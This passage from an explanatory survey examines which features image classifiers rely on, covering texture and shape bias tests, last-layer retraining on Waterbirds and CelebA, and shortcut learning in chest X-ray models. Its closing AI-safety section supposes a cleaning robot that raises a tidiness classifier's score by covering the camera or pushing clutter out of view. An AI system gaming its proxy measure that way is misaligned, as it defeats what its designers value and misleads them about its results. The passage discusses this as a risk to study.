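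Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in the original pictures. Agreement on the textures was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers also object to the score, which divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right therefore scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

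#### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with suppression. They took 800 photographs, weakened one type of feature in each, and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape. A smoothing filter weakens texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. The table gives each observer's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original photographs:

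| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Shuffling the pieces of an image cut into a 6 by 6 grid leaves the texture intact inside each piece, which is about 37 pixels wide. A network that used only fine texture should still classify the shuffled images well, but the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Although BagNets show that a network can classify many pictures from small patches,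 this result suggests that an ordinary ResNet-50 also needs larger-scale structure.

The comparison between shape and texture is weaker because the two kinds of suppression differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The drop for local shape may be larger partly because the shuffle removed more of it. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't isolate the features completely.

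The features a network relies on also depend on the type of picture. ResNet-50s trained on medical pictures relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture. This may be sensible, since doctors use colour to examine tissue slides and a field seen from above has no distinctive outline. Relying on texture therefore doesn't always mean ignoring what people care about.

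#### Results for current models

Kim and colleagues built a test from pictures that contain mainly one cue, either shape or texture. They used ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. Each picture scores 1/r, where r is the rank the network gives the correct class among all its classes, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. Averaging the shape and texture pictures separately gives the network a score for each cue.

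An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 both preferred shape. Among networks with the same architecture, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score higher on both shape and texture, so a network can get better at recognizing shape without getting worse at recognizing texture.

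However, a test with separate cues measures whether a network can use each one. It doesn't show which cue decides the answer when both are present. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so a preference may partly reflect which classes are easier to classify. Kim and colleagues support their test by showing that it gives the results they expected from various training methods, but this is weak support if those expectations are uncertain.

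"Texture bias" is thus too simple a description of convolutional networks, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. The original finding that people and networks respond very differently to conflicting cues still holds for the pictures and networks it tested. The newer results also show that networks with modern and basic training can differ as much as networks with different architectures.

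### Object features that the output neglects

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a classifier that relies on the background has often learned what the object looks like but gives this information too little weight.

Their main example is Waterbirds, a collection made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background, and reported the lowest of the four.

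A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way was much less accurate on unusual combinations of bird and background. In one version of the experiment, where every training picture had a matching background, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. The same network reached 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues placed the same test birds on plain grey, so it could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had outweighed them in its predictions.

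Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. Suppose a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird" even though the duck counted toward "waterbird". If the forest subtracted only 0.5, the total would be 1.5 and the network would answer correctly.

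Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, changes only these weights. It keeps every layer up to the penultimate one, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. They also applied it to CelebA, a collection of portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures show blond men:

| Collection and measure | Before refitting | After refitting |
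|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, average | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, average | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The average fell because it weights the groups by how common they were in training, where the background or the person's sex helped predict the label. For the worst group, refitting one layer did about as well as Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels and reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

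#### Where refitting falls short

Refitting can help only if the earlier layers have kept the object's features in a form that a weighted sum can use. The networks for Waterbirds had probably already learned a lot about birds from training on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy clue (a handwritten 0 or 1) in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half.

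When the easy clue always matched the label, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear probe could still decode the harder clue accurately from the last convolutional layer when that clue was a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a photograph of a car or a truck, the probe was accurate only if the easy clue sometimes didn't match the label during training. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an easy feature can keep a network from representing a harder one in a form a probe can read.

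Refitting only the last layer also has a limited effect on a network's reliance on texture. Refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures raised its preference for shape over texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the entire network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both types of picture and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. It classified images by shape only 20.5% of the time, slightly less than an ordinary ResNet-50, but it was more accurate and did better on object detection. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer gave more weight to texture. If so, a preference score is weak evidence of which features a network has learned.

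Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to misleading clues. Building a balanced set also requires someone to know which clue is misleading and to find enough pictures in which it fails. Kirichenko and colleagues mention later work that does not require group labels and instead gives more weight to held-out pictures with a high loss, but this still requires some pictures on which the clue leads to mistakes.

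### What an intervention adds to a probe

The new last layer in these experiments is itself a linear probe whose output becomes the classifier's output. Before refitting, a probe would have found the bird's features in the network that kept outputting "landbird". Refitting changes the network's outputs but not its penultimate layer, so a probe could decode exactly the same information from that layer as before. A probe therefore can't show how much weight the classifier gives a feature.

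In an intervention, researchers change a feature and measure the effect on the output. They can edit the picture, for example by putting the same bird on grey, water and land backgrounds. They can also change the activations directly, which avoids having to edit one feature of a picture without altering others, but may produce combinations of activations that no picture would cause.

#### Editing X-rays

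In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a chosen medical finding to a real chest X-ray while leaving the patient's other anatomy largely unchanged. Radiologists judged about 93% of the edited images realistic. The researchers then added one finding at a time to X-rays of healthy patients and recorded several current networks' scores for the other findings.

Adding one finding to an image often raised the ratings for other findings too. Adding a lung mass raised the ratings of Ark+, a large pretrained network, by 20 to 58 percentile points across the other findings, even though Ark+ depended on such shortcuts less than the other models in the study. These scores partly respond to signs of illness in general, while a doctor who asks about one disease would want a score that responds to signs of that disease.

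The exact amounts are uncertain because the edits sometimes changed more than intended. When the tool was meant to add some other finding, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the pictures, and in 92% when the added finding was fluid in the lungs. A network that raised its rating for an enlarged heart in such pictures may have been right. Training a new network on edited pictures largely removed the effect and improved AUC on several collections, but the new network tended to underrate findings when another was present.

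In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used a cruder intervention, covering parts of chest X-rays. Networks trained on complete images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible, for all five conditions tested. Some of these conditions also affect areas outside the lungs, so this doesn't prove that the networks used a shortcut in every case. But networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a prediction from the patient's age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. The same method gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, where performance fell close to chance when the researchers hid the part of the eye that doctors examine.

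#### Information that is present but cancels out

A network can keep information about the background and still give an answer that barely depends on it. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, studied how this happens by changing the background texture behind birds and pets. When an edit changes a layer slightly, its effect on the output is approximately a sum of contributions tᵢ from the layer's units or groups of units. Shu compares the square of this sum with the sum of the squares:

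R = (Σ tᵢ)² / Σ tᵢ²

If two groups contribute 3 and 2, they reinforce each other, and R is 25/13, or about 1.9. If they contribute 3 and −2 instead, they mostly cancel, and R is 1/13, or about 0.08. In both cases, each group responds strongly to the background, so a probe could find the background in either group.

Shu divided a layer's units into four fixed blocks and compared their responses to edited pictures. Each block's response to an edit matched the other three blocks' responses to the same picture better than their responses to other pictures, so information about the background was spread over the whole layer. In a network that classifies pet breeds, the 512 individual channels reinforced one another in 248 of 444 pictures, while the group with positive weights for the class partly cancelled the group with negative weights.

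Whether units count as using the background also depends on which output is measured. In a vision transformer, Shu weakened one group's response to the background by 10% and measured the difference between the logits of two classes. The background's average effect on this difference rose by about 0.00019 for one pair of classes and fell by about 0.00011 for another. A second group of units showed the opposite pattern. The experiment shows that a group's role can reverse, but the changes are far too small to affect many answers, so it provides little evidence about practical importance.

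Cancellation also isn't a special mechanism for ignoring backgrounds. In the same transformer, changes in random directions cancelled about as strongly as changes in texture, and in Swin-T, another transformer, texture contributions slightly reinforced one another. When Shu blurred the pictures of pets, cancellation became stronger in relative terms (R fell from 0.906 to 0.619), but the background's net effect grew and accuracy dropped from 87.6% to 25.9%. A low R therefore doesn't guarantee that the output depends little on the background, so researchers also need to measure the size of the effect.

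#### "Useful" to whom?

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties of an internal state. Three correspond closely to information being present, readable and used. The fourth is usefulness for the system's goals. For example, a rat might have easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help it find food.

A feature can be useful for a system's goals without being relevant to people. In Zech and colleagues' study, information about the hospital was present in the X-rays, helped with the training task and was easy for a network to extract, and the training experiments indicate that networks also used it. It had all four of Baker and colleagues' properties but was still the wrong basis for a diagnosis. Someone has to judge relevance separately, by asking what the label is for.

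### Where networks and people agree

The cases above show that accurate networks can rely on different features than people do, but some networks come close to people. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the CLIP vision transformer was within about 3 percentage points of people under every type of suppression. When local shape was disrupted, it kept 75.8% of its accuracy, people kept 76.3%, and the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 27.6%.

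Training seems to matter more than size. Burgert and colleagues also tested two vision transformers that had the same number of weights as CLIP's, 86.6 million, but were trained on class labels. These models kept 63.6% and 73.0% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted. CLIP was trained on captions, which may favour objects over surface detail, but it was also trained on different images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the images. Burgert and colleagues cite work by Muttenthaler and others, which found that agreement with how people organise concepts also depends more on the training signal than on scale.

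Similar overall accuracy is only preliminary evidence that networks and people agree on individual pictures. If two observers each classify 76% of pictures correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on about 36% of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues note earlier findings that even robust networks make different mistakes from people. The choice of photographs may also have favored the networks, because the researchers mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence.

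Networks can agree with one another about features that people don't see, so agreement among networks is poor evidence of agreement with people. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples also fooled ordinary networks of that design. This agreement may depend on a shared training method, because Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer badly between networks trained by different methods. Some researchers expect capable networks to converge on similar representations, whatever their architecture, and people might share those representations if they reflected the structure of the world.

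### When the label stands for something people value

In AI safety, the argument from accuracy matters most when a classifier's score is used as a proxy for something people value. Suppose a cleaning robot uses a classifier to judge from camera pictures whether a room is tidy. The classifier agrees with people on 99% of held-out pictures, so its designers infer that it has learned what people mean by "tidy".

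The test supports only the claim that the classifier will agree with people about as often on other pictures from the same source. Before using it in new homes, its designers would need to test it on pictures from those homes, as Zech and colleagues needed pictures from Indiana. Testing it on rooms where tidiness doesn't go along with likely clues, such as bright lighting, would give better evidence about what the score depends on.

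The problem is harder when the robot chooses its actions to raise the score. It then searches for high-scoring pictures, much as an adversarial attack does, and may find some that look nothing like a tidy room or the test pictures. Average accuracy is a very poor guide to the results of such a search. The robot can't usually change individual pixels, so the danger may be smaller than attacks on pixels suggest, but it might be able to cover the camera or push everything out of view.

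Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks will use any predictive feature unless training includes human priors about which features should count. Kirichenko and colleagues are more optimistic about backgrounds and similar clues, because they find that ordinary training often learns the right features and only the final weights need refitting. The two views are compatible, since they concern different features. But refitting requires examples in which the misleading clue and the property people care about don't occur together, and it doesn't protect against clues that nobody has noticed.

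Even a classifier that predicts its labels perfectly may not detect what the labels stand for. The NIH's pneumonia labels came from a program that searched radiologists' written reports, and Mount Sinai's came from a similar program trained on 405 reports. The networks therefore learned to predict whether these programs would label a report as pneumonia, which doesn't always match whether the patient has it.
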